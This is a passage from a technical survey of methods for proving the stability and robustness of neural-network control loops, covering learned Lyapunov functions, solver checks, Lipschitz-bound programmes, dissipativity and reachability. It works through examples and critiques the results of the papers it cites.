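If the error bars contain the true dynamics at all states at once with probability 1 − δ, then with the same probability every certified set lies inside the true region of attraction, and the plant stays in that region during every measurement. Berkenkamp and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of the algorithm, by exploring, eventually certifies about as large a region as the chosen V and the assumed steepness limits allow.

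They tested the practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum with limited torque. Their initial model of the pendulum had too low a mass and no friction. The controller had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons, and V was the controller's expected future cost, stored on a triangulated grid. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one, and the pendulum had never fallen. However, they set the error bars at two standard deviations because the theoretical ones were too wide for efficient learning. The narrower error bars hold with high probability at each state individually but not at all states together, so the joint guarantee does not apply to this experiment. The grid is also impractical for plants with many state variables.

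### Training against counterexamples

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, made V itself a neural network and replaced the grid with a solver. They assume that the plant's equations are known exactly. *Sum-of-squares programming*, the main established method for nonlinear plants, looks for a polynomial V and proves that it is positive by writing it as a sum of squares. But some very simple stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function, and a network can take many more shapes than a polynomial can. Chang and colleagues use tanh neurons because their plants run in continuous time, where the conditions involve the slope of V, and a ReLU has no slope at its corner.

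Training minimises a loss over sampled states x₁, …, x_N:

(1/N) Σ [max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, dV/dt(xᵢ))] + V(0)².

The first term is positive wherever V is negative, the second is positive wherever V increases as the closed-loop system moves, and the last is positive if V is not zero at the equilibrium. Since dV/dt depends on the controller through the plant's equations, gradient descent can adjust the controller and V together. V starts from random weights, but the controller starts from a *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR), the linear rule that minimises a quadratic cost for the plant's linear approximation, because random starting values rarely led to good controllers.

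A loss of zero proves very little. A network that outputs zero everywhere achieves it, although it is not a Lyapunov function, and a violation as narrow as the spike can sit between any two samples. Chang and colleagues therefore alternate training with a search for violations:

1. Train V and the controller on the current samples.
2. Pass both to dReal, a solver for nonlinear constraints, which searches the whole region for a state with ‖x‖² ≥ ε where V(x) ≤ 0 or dV/dt ≥ 0.
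3. If dReal returns such states, add them to the samples and go back to step 1.
4. If no such state exists, stop. V is then a proven Lyapunov function on the region, except in a small ball around the equilibrium.

An optional term in the loss controls how quickly V rises away from the equilibrium and is used to enlarge the region of attraction. The cycle is not guaranteed to end, even if the plant has a stabilising controller.

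### What the solver's answer means

Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) explain in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* that the solver covers infinitely many states by checking boxes instead of points. For example, if dx/dt = −x + x³ and V = x²/2, then dV/dt = −x² + x⁴. For x between 0.5 and 0.6, the first term is at most −0.25 and the second at most 0.13, so dV/dt is at most −0.12 at every state in the box. If the bounds are inconclusive, the solver splits the box and tries again, until the boxes are narrower than a tolerance δ.

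dReal can give two answers, and they differ in strength. If it reports that the constraints have no solution, then no violation exists anywhere in the region, whatever the value of δ. The other answer is a state that satisfies a slightly loosened version of the constraints. This may be a false alarm, for example a state where V falls, but only just. A false alarm costs another round of training but cannot lead to a false proof.

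The small ball is necessary because the method fails at the equilibrium. For x between 0 and 0.1, the bounds in the example allow dV/dt to be as high as 0.0001, although its true value is never positive there. Splitting the interval into smaller boxes does not help, because the box that touches zero always has a slightly positive upper bound on dV/dt, so the solver would keep reporting false alarms.

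Leaving out the ball weakens the conclusion. The proof shows that trajectories from the certified region reach the ball, but inside it they could circle or settle at a point other than the equilibrium. Chang and colleagues consider disturbances of that size physically insignificant. In their final checks ε was between 0.01 and 0.04, which by their formula means a radius of 0.1 to 0.2. That is small compared with the pendulum's checked region, which has a radius of 6, but less so compared with a two-link robot's, which has a radius of 0.5. An analysis of the linear approximation can often prove that trajectories inside the ball converge to the equilibrium, and later papers add one.

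### Larger regions, mostly linear controllers

Chang and colleagues tested the method on four simulated plants. Their running times have no stated unit but are presumably in seconds:

| Plant | State variables | Training time | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 25.5 | 0.6 |
| Vehicle following a circular path | 2 | 36.3 | 0.2 |
| Ducted fan, a model of a hovering aircraft | 6 | 1,455 | 51 |
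| Two-link balancing robot | 4 | 6,000 | 458 |

For the fan and the robot, they relaxed the conditions slightly after training to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so those two certificates are a little weaker than the theorem requires.

"Neural Lyapunov Control" reports regions of attraction 300 to 600 percent larger than those of the LQR baseline. For the pendulum, the learned Lyapunov function V satisfies the Lyapunov conditions throughout a disc of radius 6, while the LQR region is an ellipse with diameters of 6 and 0.1, and the sum-of-squares region is an ellipse with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2. However, the disc is not a region of attraction, because trajectories can leave it. The LQR region should instead be compared with the largest set V(x) ≤ c inside the disc, which is about three times as large according to the paper.

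The sum-of-squares comparison depends only on the pendulum, because the sum-of-squares functions for the other plants failed dReal's check. Chang and colleagues write that the pendulum's function passed, but that many simulated trajectories left its region. These results contradict each other if the check and the simulations used the same region and controller.

The controllers in this work were almost always linear, and the neural network was used mainly for the proof. The larger regions came from better-tuned linear rules and from a V that fitted the plant's true behaviour more closely than an ellipse could.

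### Three networks and a mixed-integer solver

Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, used neural networks for the controller, the Lyapunov function and the model of the plant, which they fitted to simulated data. All the neurons are leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. Every quantity in the Lyapunov conditions is then piecewise linear.

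This creates a difficulty for V. Around the equilibrium x*, a piecewise linear network is usually just a sloping plane, so it is negative on one side. Dai and colleagues therefore write

V(x) = φ(x) − φ(x*) + |R(x − x*)|₁,

where φ is the network, R is a trained matrix and |·|₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The last term has the shape of an upturned pyramid with its tip at the equilibrium. If R is large enough, it outweighs the slope of the plane.

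To check the conditions, they turn each neuron into linear inequalities with one variable that can only be 0 or 1. For an ordinary ReLU w = max(0, y) whose input lies between −2 and 3, these are

w ≥ 0, w ≥ y, w ≤ 3b, w ≤ y + 2(1 − b), with b equal to 0 or 1.

Setting b = 1 forces w = y, and b = 0 forces w = 0. A *mixed-integer* solver can then find the state in a given box where the conditions fail by the largest amount. If the largest violation is zero, reached at the equilibrium, the conditions hold throughout the box. Because the solver handles piecewise linear functions exactly, the proof does not have to exclude a ball around the equilibrium. A last optimisation finds the lowest value of V on the boundary of the box, and the states inside the box with lower values of V form a certified region of attraction.

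If the check fails, there are two ways to continue. The first adds the violating states to the training samples, as Chang and colleagues do. The second uses no samples. It fixes the neurons' on/off pattern at the worst state, which turns the size of the violation into an explicit formula in the weights, and moves the weights to reduce it. Dai and colleagues timed both on fairly small regions:

| | Pendulum | Planar quadrotor | 3D quadrotor |
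|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Adding counterexamples | 8.4 s | 948 s | no solution after 5 days |
| Reducing the worst violation | 224 s | 1,005 s | 65.7 hours |

These figures are averages over ten runs, or three for the 3D quadrotor, and exclude two planar quadrotor runs in which the first method timed out. Larger regions took up to three hours for the pendulum and a day for the planar quadrotor. Dai and colleagues suspect that the first method overfits, removing violations at the stored states but creating new ones elsewhere. In 12 dimensions, a manageable number of samples leaves much of the state space uncovered. They do not regard the comparison as conclusive.

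In 10,000 simulations of the planar quadrotor with its original equations, the neural controller reached hovering from 9,996 starting states. An LQR controller did so from 8,078, and the neural controller succeeded from all of those too. Some of the starting states lay outside the verified box, so the results include states that the proof does not cover. The LQR controller often failed because it commanded more thrust than the rotors could produce, and it recovered from many more states when the thrust limits were raised. Much of the neural controller's advantage may therefore come from training with the limits in place.

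The certificate, however, applies only to the network model of the plant. For the 3D quadrotor, this model had a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times that of the models of the other two systems, and a more accurate network would have been too large for the solver. When Dai and colleagues simulated the original equations, V sometimes rose, so the certificate did not hold for them, although the quadrotor still reached hovering every time.

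### Putting the model error into the proof

Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, deal with this gap by asking for more than the theorem needs. One network learns the plant's equations from samples. A second stage then trains V and the controller against dReal's counterexamples, as before, but requires

dV/dt < −β

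along the learned model, for some β > 0. If the slope of V never exceeds M and the model's error never exceeds e, the true dV/dt differs from the modelled one by at most Me. The proof therefore carries over to the real plant if Me < β.

The error e has to cover states that nobody sampled. Zhou and colleagues bound it by way of the nearest sample, at most a distance d away. Between the two points, the plant's true rate of change can vary by at most K_f d and the model's by at most K_φ d, where K_f and K_φ are their Lipschitz constants. At the sample itself the model is wrong by at most α. Adding these up gives

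e ≤ K_f d + α + K_φ d.

For a unicycle-type robot following a circular path, the values were K_f = 45, K_φ = 108, d = 0.0001 and α = 0.007, so e is at most 0.0223. With M = 4.43, the product Me is at most 0.099, just below the chosen β of 0.1. For an inverted pendulum, K_φ was 634 and K_f was 33. More than four fifths of the pendulum's error allowance came from the model network's possible steepness between samples, so a tighter bound on the network's Lipschitz constant would have helped more than a closer fit to the data.

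This approach has to exclude a ball around the equilibrium, however good the solver is, because dV/dt is zero at the equilibrium and so cannot be below −β there or close by. Zhou and colleagues assume that the plant's linear approximation is known and that a quadratic Lyapunov function derived from it proves stability inside the ball.

They must also know K_f, which depends on the equations that are assumed to be unknown. In the experiments they could calculate it from the true equations. The distance d also requires a large number of samples. Having one within 0.0001 of every state of the unicycle and every input from −5 to 5 would take trillions, although the proof needs samples only near the inputs that the controller actually applies. For a simpler test system with two state variables and no input, they used nine million noise-free samples. The certified regions were larger than those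 of LQR, and all three learned functions were valid for the true equations. But the controllers again made little use of a network's flexibility. The pendulum controller is a weighted sum of angle and speed, passed through a single tanh that limits the torque.

Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because data alone permit any behaviour between the samples. Tacchi, Lian and Jones (2024), in *Robustly Learning Regions of Attraction from Fixed Data*, list three that work: a Lipschitz constant, limits on higher derivatives, and a limit on the plant's complexity as measured by a chosen kernel. Berkenkamp and colleagues use the last of these in their exploration theorem. Suppose a plant with one state variable has a Lipschitz constant of 2, and someone measures dx/dt = −1 at x = 1. At x = 1.1 the rate must lie between −1.2 and −0.8, so the state is still moving towards zero. At x = 1.5 the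 rate could be zero, and only another measurement can show that the state is still moving towards zero there. Tacchi and colleagues look for a piecewise linear V that falls for every rate of change that the data and the Lipschitz constant allow. Finding it is a convex problem, but their method analyses a given closed loop and does not train a controller.

### A levitation controller from 50 samples

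Hu and colleagues need far less data because they assume much more about the plant. They assume its equations are weighted sums of known functions, such as x₁, u and x₁x₂, and that only the weights are unknown. Extra functions in the list do no harm. If the samples are varied enough and free of noise, solving a set of linear equations gives the exact weights. But if the list lacks a function that appears in the plant's true equations, the model is wrong everywhere, and the proof does not account for this error.

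Hu and colleagues' main example with input limits is a simulated iron ball under an electromagnet, with three state variables: the magnetic flux, the air gap and the ball's momentum. Without control, the ball falls or sticks to the magnet. Six functions describe the plant, and 50 samples were enough to identify it. The controller has a hidden layer of 80 neurons, unlike the nearly linear rules of Chang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, and a final tanh keeps the voltage within its limits. Hu and colleagues subtract each network's output at the equilibrium, so that V and the control correction are exactly zero there. They also train V to resemble a simple bowl-shaped function before the joint training. During training, fast numerical searches look for counterexamples first, and dReal checks only the candidates for which they find none.

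dReal confirmed the conditions for air gaps within 1.5 mm of the 7 mm target and corresponding ranges of the other variables, except for a ball of radius 0.04 in rescaled units. Inside the ball, Hu and colleagues use a quadratic Lyapunov function for the linear approximation. They calculate that it remains valid far enough out to cover any ball of radius up to 0.0617, so the two proofs overlap. This calculation depends on how sharply the closed-loop equations curve inside the ball, and they take the largest curvature found at densely sampled points. The last step of the proof thus has the weakness that the solver was brought in to remove. Interval bounds on the curvature could repair it.

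For noisy data, they require V to fall for every set of weights that the measurements allow. The condition becomes

2(dV/dt along the model) + αp(x) + q(x)/α < 0,

where training chooses the constant α > 0. The term p(x) grows with the noise bound and the slope of V. The term q(x) is the squared size of the weights needed to build the plant's behaviour at x out of the recorded samples, much like the quantity that Berberich and colleagues penalise in their planner. Both terms vanish at the equilibrium, so this condition, unlike a constant β, does not rule out a proof of convergence to the equilibrium itself.

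Hu and colleagues certified a controller for a simulated pendulum in this way, from 50 samples with errors of up to 0.01 in each measured rate of change. They found certification harder with longer recordings, though it still succeeded with 1,000 samples. A longer recording does not make the proof easier because the bound allows for the worst possible error in every sample, so random errors do not average out.

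## Quadratic constraints and Lipschitz bounds for neural networks, from 2019

When Zhou and colleagues certified their pendulum controller, most of the error allowance covered how steeply the model network might vary between samples. Since 2019, control engineers have found tighter bounds on this steepness, known as Lipschitz bounds. In the proof, they replace each neuron with a quadratic inequality that it satisfies, and a convex solver combines the inequalities. The technique can also prove that a control loop containing a network is stable, and it applies to networks that aren't used for control, such as image classifiers.

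### An inequality in place of a neuron

Consider the loop

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − tanh(x(k)).

As in the earlier tanh loop, bounds on the ratio tanh(x)/x limit the factor that multiplies the state at each step. The global bounds of 0 and 1 allow factors from 0.2 to 1.2, so they don't prove that the state shrinks. But while |x| is below about 5, the ratio exceeds 0.2, so the factor stays below 1 and the state shrinks. No proof of convergence to zero could cover a larger interval, because the loop has another equilibrium very close to 5, where tanh(x) is almost 1 and 1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5.

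With hundreds of neurons, nobody can read off the factor like this, so engineers write the bound in a form that a computer can handle. A function w = φ(x) lies in the *sector* [α, β] if

(w − αx)(βx − w) ≥ 0,

which means that its graph lies between the lines αx and βx. For |x| up to 3.99, tanh lies in the sector [0.25, 1]. Take V = x² as the Lyapunov function. Its change over one step is

(1.2x − w)² − x² = 0.44x² − 2.4xw + w².

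Adding twice the sector expression (w − 0.25x)(x − w) gives

−0.06x² + 0.1xw − w²,

which is negative unless x and w are both zero. Since the added expression is never negative, the change in V must be negative too. The proof uses nothing about tanh except the inequality.

The factor 2 is a *multiplier*. It can be any nonnegative number, and the proof succeeds if some choice makes the sum negative. A multiplier of 2.5 works for every lower sector limit above 0.2, which recovers the whole interval up to about 5. With the global sector [0, 1], no multiplier works, because the term 0.44x² remains.

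A network with n neurons has n such inequalities, each with its own multiplier. Finding the multipliers is a *semidefinite programme*, a convex problem whose constraint requires a matrix to have no positive eigenvalues. This takes much less computation than Tanaka's tests from the 1990s, which had to check up to 2ⁿ corner systems, but it may fail on some stable loops that the older tests would have passed.

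### Sensitivity and adversarial inputs

A sector compares a neuron's output with its output at one fixed point. To bound a network's steepness everywhere, an engineer has to compare any two inputs. The *Lipschitz constant* of a function f is the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

For a controller, L limits how much a measurement error can change the command. For a classifier, it limits the effect of *adversarial inputs*, such as images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's answer. A classifier scores each class and picks the one with the highest score. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) shows that if the top score leads all others by at least m, no input change smaller than m/(√2L) can alter the answer. With a lead of 5, the answer stays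 the same for input changes of size up to 0.35 if L is 10, but only up to 0.035 if L is 100.

A low Lipschitz constant L does not guarantee robustness. Dividing every score by ten divides both L and the top score's lead over the others by ten, so the classifier is no more robust than before.

Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, prove that computing the Lipschitz constant L exactly is NP-hard even for networks with two layers. The simplest upper bound is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a vector. For example, the network relu(x) + relu(−x) computes |x|, so its true constant is 1. Its first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which is √2 times as long. Its second layer adds two numbers, which can also stretch a vector by √2, so the bound is 2. The bound is too high because the second layer stretches by √2 only if both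 numbers change equally, and the first layer always changes them in opposite directions. In a deep network, such overestimates multiply from layer to layer.

### A semidefinite programme for the Lipschitz constant

Fazlyab and colleagues' programme takes these directions into account. For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₁φ(W₀x + b₀) + b₁, let Δx be the difference between two inputs. Let Δv = W₀Δx and Δw be the resulting differences in what enters and leaves the neurons. Since the slopes of ReLU and tanh lie between 0 and 1, each neuron i satisfies

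Δwᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≥ 0.

The programme finds the smallest ρ for which

```
| −ρI     W₀ᵀT          |
| TW₀     −2T + W₁ᵀW₁   |   ⪯  0
```

for some diagonal matrix T of nonnegative multipliers tᵢ. The symbol ⪯ 0 means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalues. Multiplying it from both sides by the vector (Δx, Δw) gives

‖Δf‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + 2Σ tᵢΔwᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≤ 0.

The sum is never negative, so ‖Δf‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², and √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

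For relu(x) + relu(−x), setting ρ and both multipliers to 1 turns the left side into −(Δx − Δw₁ + Δw₂)², which is never positive. The programme therefore gives a bound of 1, the true Lipschitz constant.

Deeper networks need one larger matrix that covers all the layers. For classifiers of handwritten digits with five hidden layers, Fazlyab and colleagues obtained tighter bounds than two earlier methods. The computation time grew roughly with the cube of the network's width, from 5 seconds for 500 neurons in one layer to 12 minutes for 3,000. Using a single multiplier for each layer cut the time for 3,000 neurons to 8 minutes but loosened the bound.

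They also bounded the Lipschitz constant of a network of 500 layers with 100 neurons each, in about 12 minutes. To do so, they split the network into five-layer pieces and multiplied the bounds of the pieces, which reintroduces at each split the looseness that comes from multiplying the bounds of separate layers.

### An error in the permitted multipliers

The first version of Fazlyab and colleagues' theorem was wrong because it also allowed multipliers that link pairs of neurons, on the grounds that all neurons use the same function. The slope limits apply to the difference between two neurons at a single input. But a Lipschitz constant compares two inputs, so the theorem required the limits to apply to the difference between the two neurons' changes from one input to the other, where they can fail.

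Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, gave a counterexample with two ReLU neurons. The input of one rises from −1.5 to 0, and that of the other from 0 to 1. The changes in input, 1.5 and 1, differ by 0.5, and the changes in output, 0 and 1, differ by −1. Dividing the output difference by the input difference gives −2, which is outside the range from 0 to 1. They also built a network of two tanh neurons that closely follows a cosine curve, so its Lipschitz constant is about 1. The original programme accepted every positive number as a bound for this network, even those far below 1.

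The corrected version allows only diagonal T. It keeps the linked multipliers for the narrower question of how far the output can move from its value at one given input.

This error affects how far a computed certificate can be trusted, because a solver can confirm that a matrix inequality holds, but not that the inequality implies the claimed property. The original paper reported that the faulty variant gave bounds almost equal to a simple lower estimate, which looked like a sign of precision.

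### Training a classifier under a bound

Pauli and colleagues, control engineers at the University of Stuttgart, then used the corrected inequality to train classifiers. This is the clearest case of control theory applied to a network that isn't a controller. The method borrows only the inequalities that engineers had developed to analyse nonlinear parts of control loops, and involves no plant or feedback.

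When the weights are also unknown, the inequality contains products of unknown matrices, such as TW₀, and is no longer convex. Pauli and colleagues therefore fix T in advance, for example by solving the original programme for a network that they have already trained. They then rearrange the inequality so that the weights and L² enter linearly:

```
| −L²I    W₀ᵀT    0    |
| TW₀     −2T     W₁ᵀ  |   ⪯  0
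| 0       W₁      −I   |
```

The bound remains valid with a fixed T, but it may be higher than necessary.

Training uses the *alternating direction method of multipliers*, which splits a problem into two easier ones. It keeps two copies of the weights, W and W̄, and repeats three steps:

1. Gradient descent adjusts W to fit the training data, with a penalty for differing from W̄.
2. A semidefinite programme finds the W̄ and L² that minimise μL² plus the same penalty, subject to the matrix inequality. The constant μ sets the trade-off between accuracy and a low bound.
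3. An update to the penalty pushes the two copies closer together.

In a second version, the engineer chooses a limit on L beforehand, and step 2 searches for weights near W that satisfy it. Pauli and colleagues prove that the network with weights W̄ then satisfies the limit after every round, so training can stop after any of them. However, the guarantee does not cover W, the copy that gradient descent improves. Because the training loss is not convex, nobody has proved that the two copies converge, so W̄ may be less accurate than W.

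Their two experiments used the first version. One network had two hidden layers of ten neurons and sorted points in the plane into three classes. The other had one hidden layer of 50 neurons and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, after a pooling layer reduced the images to 14 by 14 pixels. For comparison, they also trained each network without a penalty and with an ordinary penalty on large weights. In the first experiment, they chose the new method's settings so that its Lipschitz bound would roughly match the one from the ordinary penalty.

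| | Test accuracy | Lipschitz bound | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, no penalty | 88.66% | 242 | 12.6 s |
| Points, penalty on weights | 86.10% | 69.5 | 16.9 s |
| Points, penalty on Lipschitz bound | 90.56% | 67.2 | 531 s |
| Digits, no penalty | 96.65% | 96.6 | 56.4 s |
| Digits, penalty on weights | 90.58% | 9.49 | 57.4 s |
| Digits, penalty on Lipschitz bound | 96.45% | 8.74 | 2,566 s |

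On the digits, the new method cut the bound by a factor of 11 and reduced accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 6 for the ordinary penalty. Training took 45 times as long, though the network had only 50 hidden neurons. On the dataset of points, accuracy rose because the network without a penalty had overfitted.

It is less clear how much robustness the smaller Lipschitz bound brought. The training loss, which penalises narrow leads, was 0.20 on the digits compared with 0.09 without a penalty, which suggests that part of the reduction in the bound came from smaller scores. When Pauli and colleagues added random noise to the images, their network did better than the others at low noise levels. They did not test it against adversarial changes, which a Lipschitz bound covers best. Later work reduced the computation needed for training. According to Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler,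 whose own method appears below, Pauli and other colleagues showed in 2022 that a barrier function can replace the repeated semidefinite programmes.

### Proving stability around a trained controller

A Lipschitz bound is sometimes enough to prove that a control loop is stable. If the plant is x(k+1) = 0.7x(k) + u(k), the loop is stable with any controller that outputs zero at zero and has a Lipschitz constant below 0.3. For the unstable plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), a Lipschitz bound alone can't prove stability, because a controller that always outputs zero satisfies any such bound and leaves the loop unstable. The proof must also use the direction in which the controller moves the state.

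Yin and colleagues therefore keep every neuron in the proof separately. For a linear plant x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) and a trained network u = π(x), their method works as follows:

1. Choose an interval around the equilibrium for the input of each first-layer neuron.
2. Pass these intervals through the network, layer by layer, to find the range of every other neuron's input.
3. Compute a sector for each neuron on its range. For tanh between −c and c, this is [tanh(c)/c, 1].
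4. Search for a positive definite matrix P and nonnegative multipliers λᵢ that satisfy the two conditions below.

With V = xᵀPx and the equilibrium at zero, the first condition is

V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) + Σ λᵢ(wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(βᵢvᵢ − wᵢ) < 0

for all nonzero values of the state and of the neurons' outputs wᵢ, where vᵢ is the input of neuron i. The second condition requires the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 to lie where the first-layer inputs stay within the chosen intervals. If both hold, V falls along every trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid. No trajectory can leave, so the sectors remain valid and every trajectory converges to the equilibrium.

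In the loop 1.2x − tanh(x), an interval of half-width 3.99 gives the sector [0.25, 1], and the method certifies every state of magnitude up to 3.99. A wider interval allows a larger ellipsoid but loosens the sector, until the first condition fails. Yin and colleagues try a range of widths and keep the best result. Narrowing the interval does not help with a ReLU neuron whose input is zero at the equilibrium, because its sector is [0, 1] at any width.

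The theorem also covers plants that are nonlinear or only partly known. The engineer separates the plant into a linear part and a remainder, which might contain a delay, an input limit or dynamics missing from the model. An *integral quadratic constraint* then bounds the remainder's behaviour over time. For example, suppose an actuator receives a signal p and adds an error q whose total energy never exceeds 1 percent of the signal's. Then

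Σ (0.01p(k)² − q(k)²) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs from the start to any later time. More general constraints first pass p and q through a filter, which lets them describe how the remainder responds at different frequencies. The solver adds these inequalities to the first condition in the same way as the neurons' sectors.

In the pendulum example, the remainder is the difference between the angle θ and sin θ. For angles up to 0.73 radians, or 42 degrees, the remainder lies between 0 and 0.087 times θ. The certified ellipsoid has to stay within these angles. The controller had two layers of 32 tanh neurons and was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with no stability condition.

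In the second example, a network of the same size keeps a car in its lane at 28 m/s. The plant has four state variables: the distance from the lane edge, the heading error and their rates of change. The proof allows for a steering limit of 30 degrees and for any stable linear actuator error with a gain of up to 0.1. It covers only a straight road, although the training included bends.

For the car, Yin and colleagues also used constraints that capture the limits on the slope of each neuron's activation function by relating the neuron's values at successive time steps. These constraints increased the volume of the certified ellipsoid by a factor of about 1.9. But they add one state variable to the analysis for each neuron, so a network with 64 neurons increases the number of state variables from a handful to about 70.

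### Networks that satisfy the bound by construction

Max Revay, Ruigang Wang and Ian Manchester avoid solving semidefinite programmes during training. They express the weights through other parameters, using formulas that make the inequality hold whatever values the parameters take, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust them freely. They developed the idea for recurrent and implicit networks. For feedforward networks, Wang and Manchester use layers of the form

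f(x) = √2 AᵀΨφ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I,

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. Every such layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. To see this, write z = √2ΨΔw. The slope inequality, with the entries of Ψ² as multipliers, gives ‖z‖² ≤ 2zᵀBΔx. Therefore

‖Δf‖² = ‖z‖² − ‖Bᵀz‖² ≤ 2zᵀBΔx − ‖Bᵀz‖² = ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δx − Bᵀz‖² ≤ ‖Δx‖².

In the smallest interesting case, A and B are the two columns of a rotation matrix with angle θ. With ReLU neurons, no constants b and θ between 0 and 90 degrees, the layer computes sin(2θ)|x|. Training can set θ anywhere in this range without making the slope exceed 1, and at 45 degrees the layer is the earlier network relu(x) + relu(−x). For larger layers, the Cayley transform, a standard formula, produces suitable matrices A and B from unrestricted ones.

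A stack of such layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and multiplying its final output by γ changes this limit to γ. *LipKernel* (2024) uses related layers to build Lipschitz-bounded convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position of an image.

The bound alone doesn't guarantee that a controller of this type will stabilise an unstable plant. One solution is to start with a conventional controller that already does. For a linear plant, the *Youla parameterisation* then describes where an engineer can add any stable network without destabilising the loop.

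### Training a controller with a limit on disturbances

Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, don't need a stabilising controller to begin with, and they guarantee more than stability. Their requirement is *dissipativity*, which Willems introduced in 1972 as a generalisation of Lyapunov's idea to systems with outside inputs. Let d be a disturbance and e an output that should stay small, such as the tracking error. The loop is dissipative for a *supply rate* s(d, e) if there is a nonnegative function S of the state, the *storage function*, with

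S(x(T)) − S(x(0)) ≤ ∫₀ᵀ s(d(t), e(t)) dt

for every time T and every trajectory. In other words, the stored quantity never rises by more than the disturbance supplies.

The choice of s determines what this proves. With s = 0 and a positive definite S, it is a proof of stability. With s = γ²‖d‖² − ‖e‖², it limits the output's total energy to γ² times that of the disturbance, for a loop that starts at rest. Take the loop dx/dt = −x + d with output e = x. Choosing S = x² gives

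dS/dt = −2x² + 2xd ≤ d² − x²,

so the limit holds with γ = 1.

Junnarkar and colleagues build a controller from a linear system that provides memory and an implicit network, a class that includes ordinary feedforward and recurrent networks. The plant is again modeled as a linear part plus a remainder described by integral quadratic constraints. They turn the dissipativity condition into a convex one that can be used to choose the controller. During training, reinforcement learning changes the controller to increase the reward, and a projection returns it to the set of controllers that satisfy the condition.

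Training therefore seeks the highest reward among controllers that meet the dissipativity requirement. The simulation used to compute the reward can be more detailed than the model in the proof, but the guarantee applies to that simulation, or to a real machine, only if the constraints on the remainder cover its differences from the model. Junnarkar and colleagues demonstrated the method in simulation, on an inverted pendulum and on a flexible rod mounted on a cart.

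### Conservatism, speed and attention layers

All these methods prove a property for every function that satisfies the inequalities, not just the trained network. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) measured the resulting error on networks small enough for an exact calculation. As the networks became wider, the true constant rose only slightly, but the error of the fast estimates kept growing. Estimated constants also rose exponentially with depth.

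Better estimates can't prevent every loss of accuracy. If two images with different correct labels are only 0.5 apart, the radii within which a classifier guarantees each correct label can't add up to more than 0.5.

Lipschitz bounds for feedforward networks now take much less time to compute. *ECLipsE* (Xu, 2024) splits the large matrix problem into a sequence of small ones, which is possible because each layer interacts directly only with its neighbours. A faster variant replaces each small problem with a formula, so it needs no semidefinite programming. For deeper networks, computation was up to several thousand times faster, with bounds close to those of earlier methods or better. This makes it practical to recompute a bound during training, although the bound alone does not prove anything about a control loop.

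A recent shortcut for closed loops applies to *positive systems*, whose states, such as concentrations or population sizes, never become negative. A nonlinear controller within a sector keeps such a loop stable if the linear controllers at the sector's edges meet two simple conditions. Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and colleagues (2025) use this result in *Robust Stability Analysis of Positive Lur'e System with Neural Network Feedback* to derive a formula for the largest model error at which the loop stays stable. They find the network's sector by multiplying the absolute values of its weight matrices, which is very fast but ignores cancellation, so it again gives 2 for relu(x) + relu(−x).

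In the example with three state variables, the formula guaranteed stability for errors up to 2.04, while simulations became unstable only at 3.15. However, the example as printed does not meet the theorem's conditions. When all three states equal 1 and the controller has the upper sector gain of 0.91, all three states increase, so the corresponding linear loop is unstable. The figures are therefore poor evidence of how conservative the method is.

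Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami (2025), in *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems*, report larger regions of attraction and better scaling than an existing method based on integral quadratic constraints. One of their two methods checks the edge of the region only at sampled points, so it could miss a violation between them, like the three-neuron spike in the grid example.

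*Attention layers*, which language models use to combine information from different words, cause a more basic difficulty. Each output is a weighted average of the inputs, and the weights depend on products of the inputs. The function that turns these products into weights is harmless, since Fazlyab and colleagues note that it satisfies a quadratic constraint with slopes between 0 and 1. The products are the problem. In a minimal layer with three numbers as inputs, let the first output be their average with weights proportional to exp(x₁xⱼ). At the inputs 0, −a and a, the slope of this output with respect to x₁ is

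(1 + 2a²)/3,

which is 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100. This layer has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. A bound is possible only if something keeps the inputs within a known range, or if the designer replaces the layer with one that avoids such products. Even with a known range, the bound for this layer grows at least with the square of the range.

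## Scaling up the verification of neural controllers, 2018 to 2026

A proof based on quadratic constraints can fail even for a network that behaves well, because the proof must also hold for many other functions that satisfy the same constraints. Other methods compute directly with the trained weights. Many of them come from software verification, and since about 2018 researchers have combined them with plant models to test how large a control loop these methods can verify.

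### Enclosing every trajectory

*Reachability analysis* computes a set that is certain to contain every state the loop can reach within a given time. It works as follows:

1. Enclose the starting states in a simple shape, such as a box.
2. Pass this shape through the network to enclose every input that the controller might apply.
3. Pass the states and inputs through the plant's equations to enclose the states at the next time step.
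4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the end of the period.

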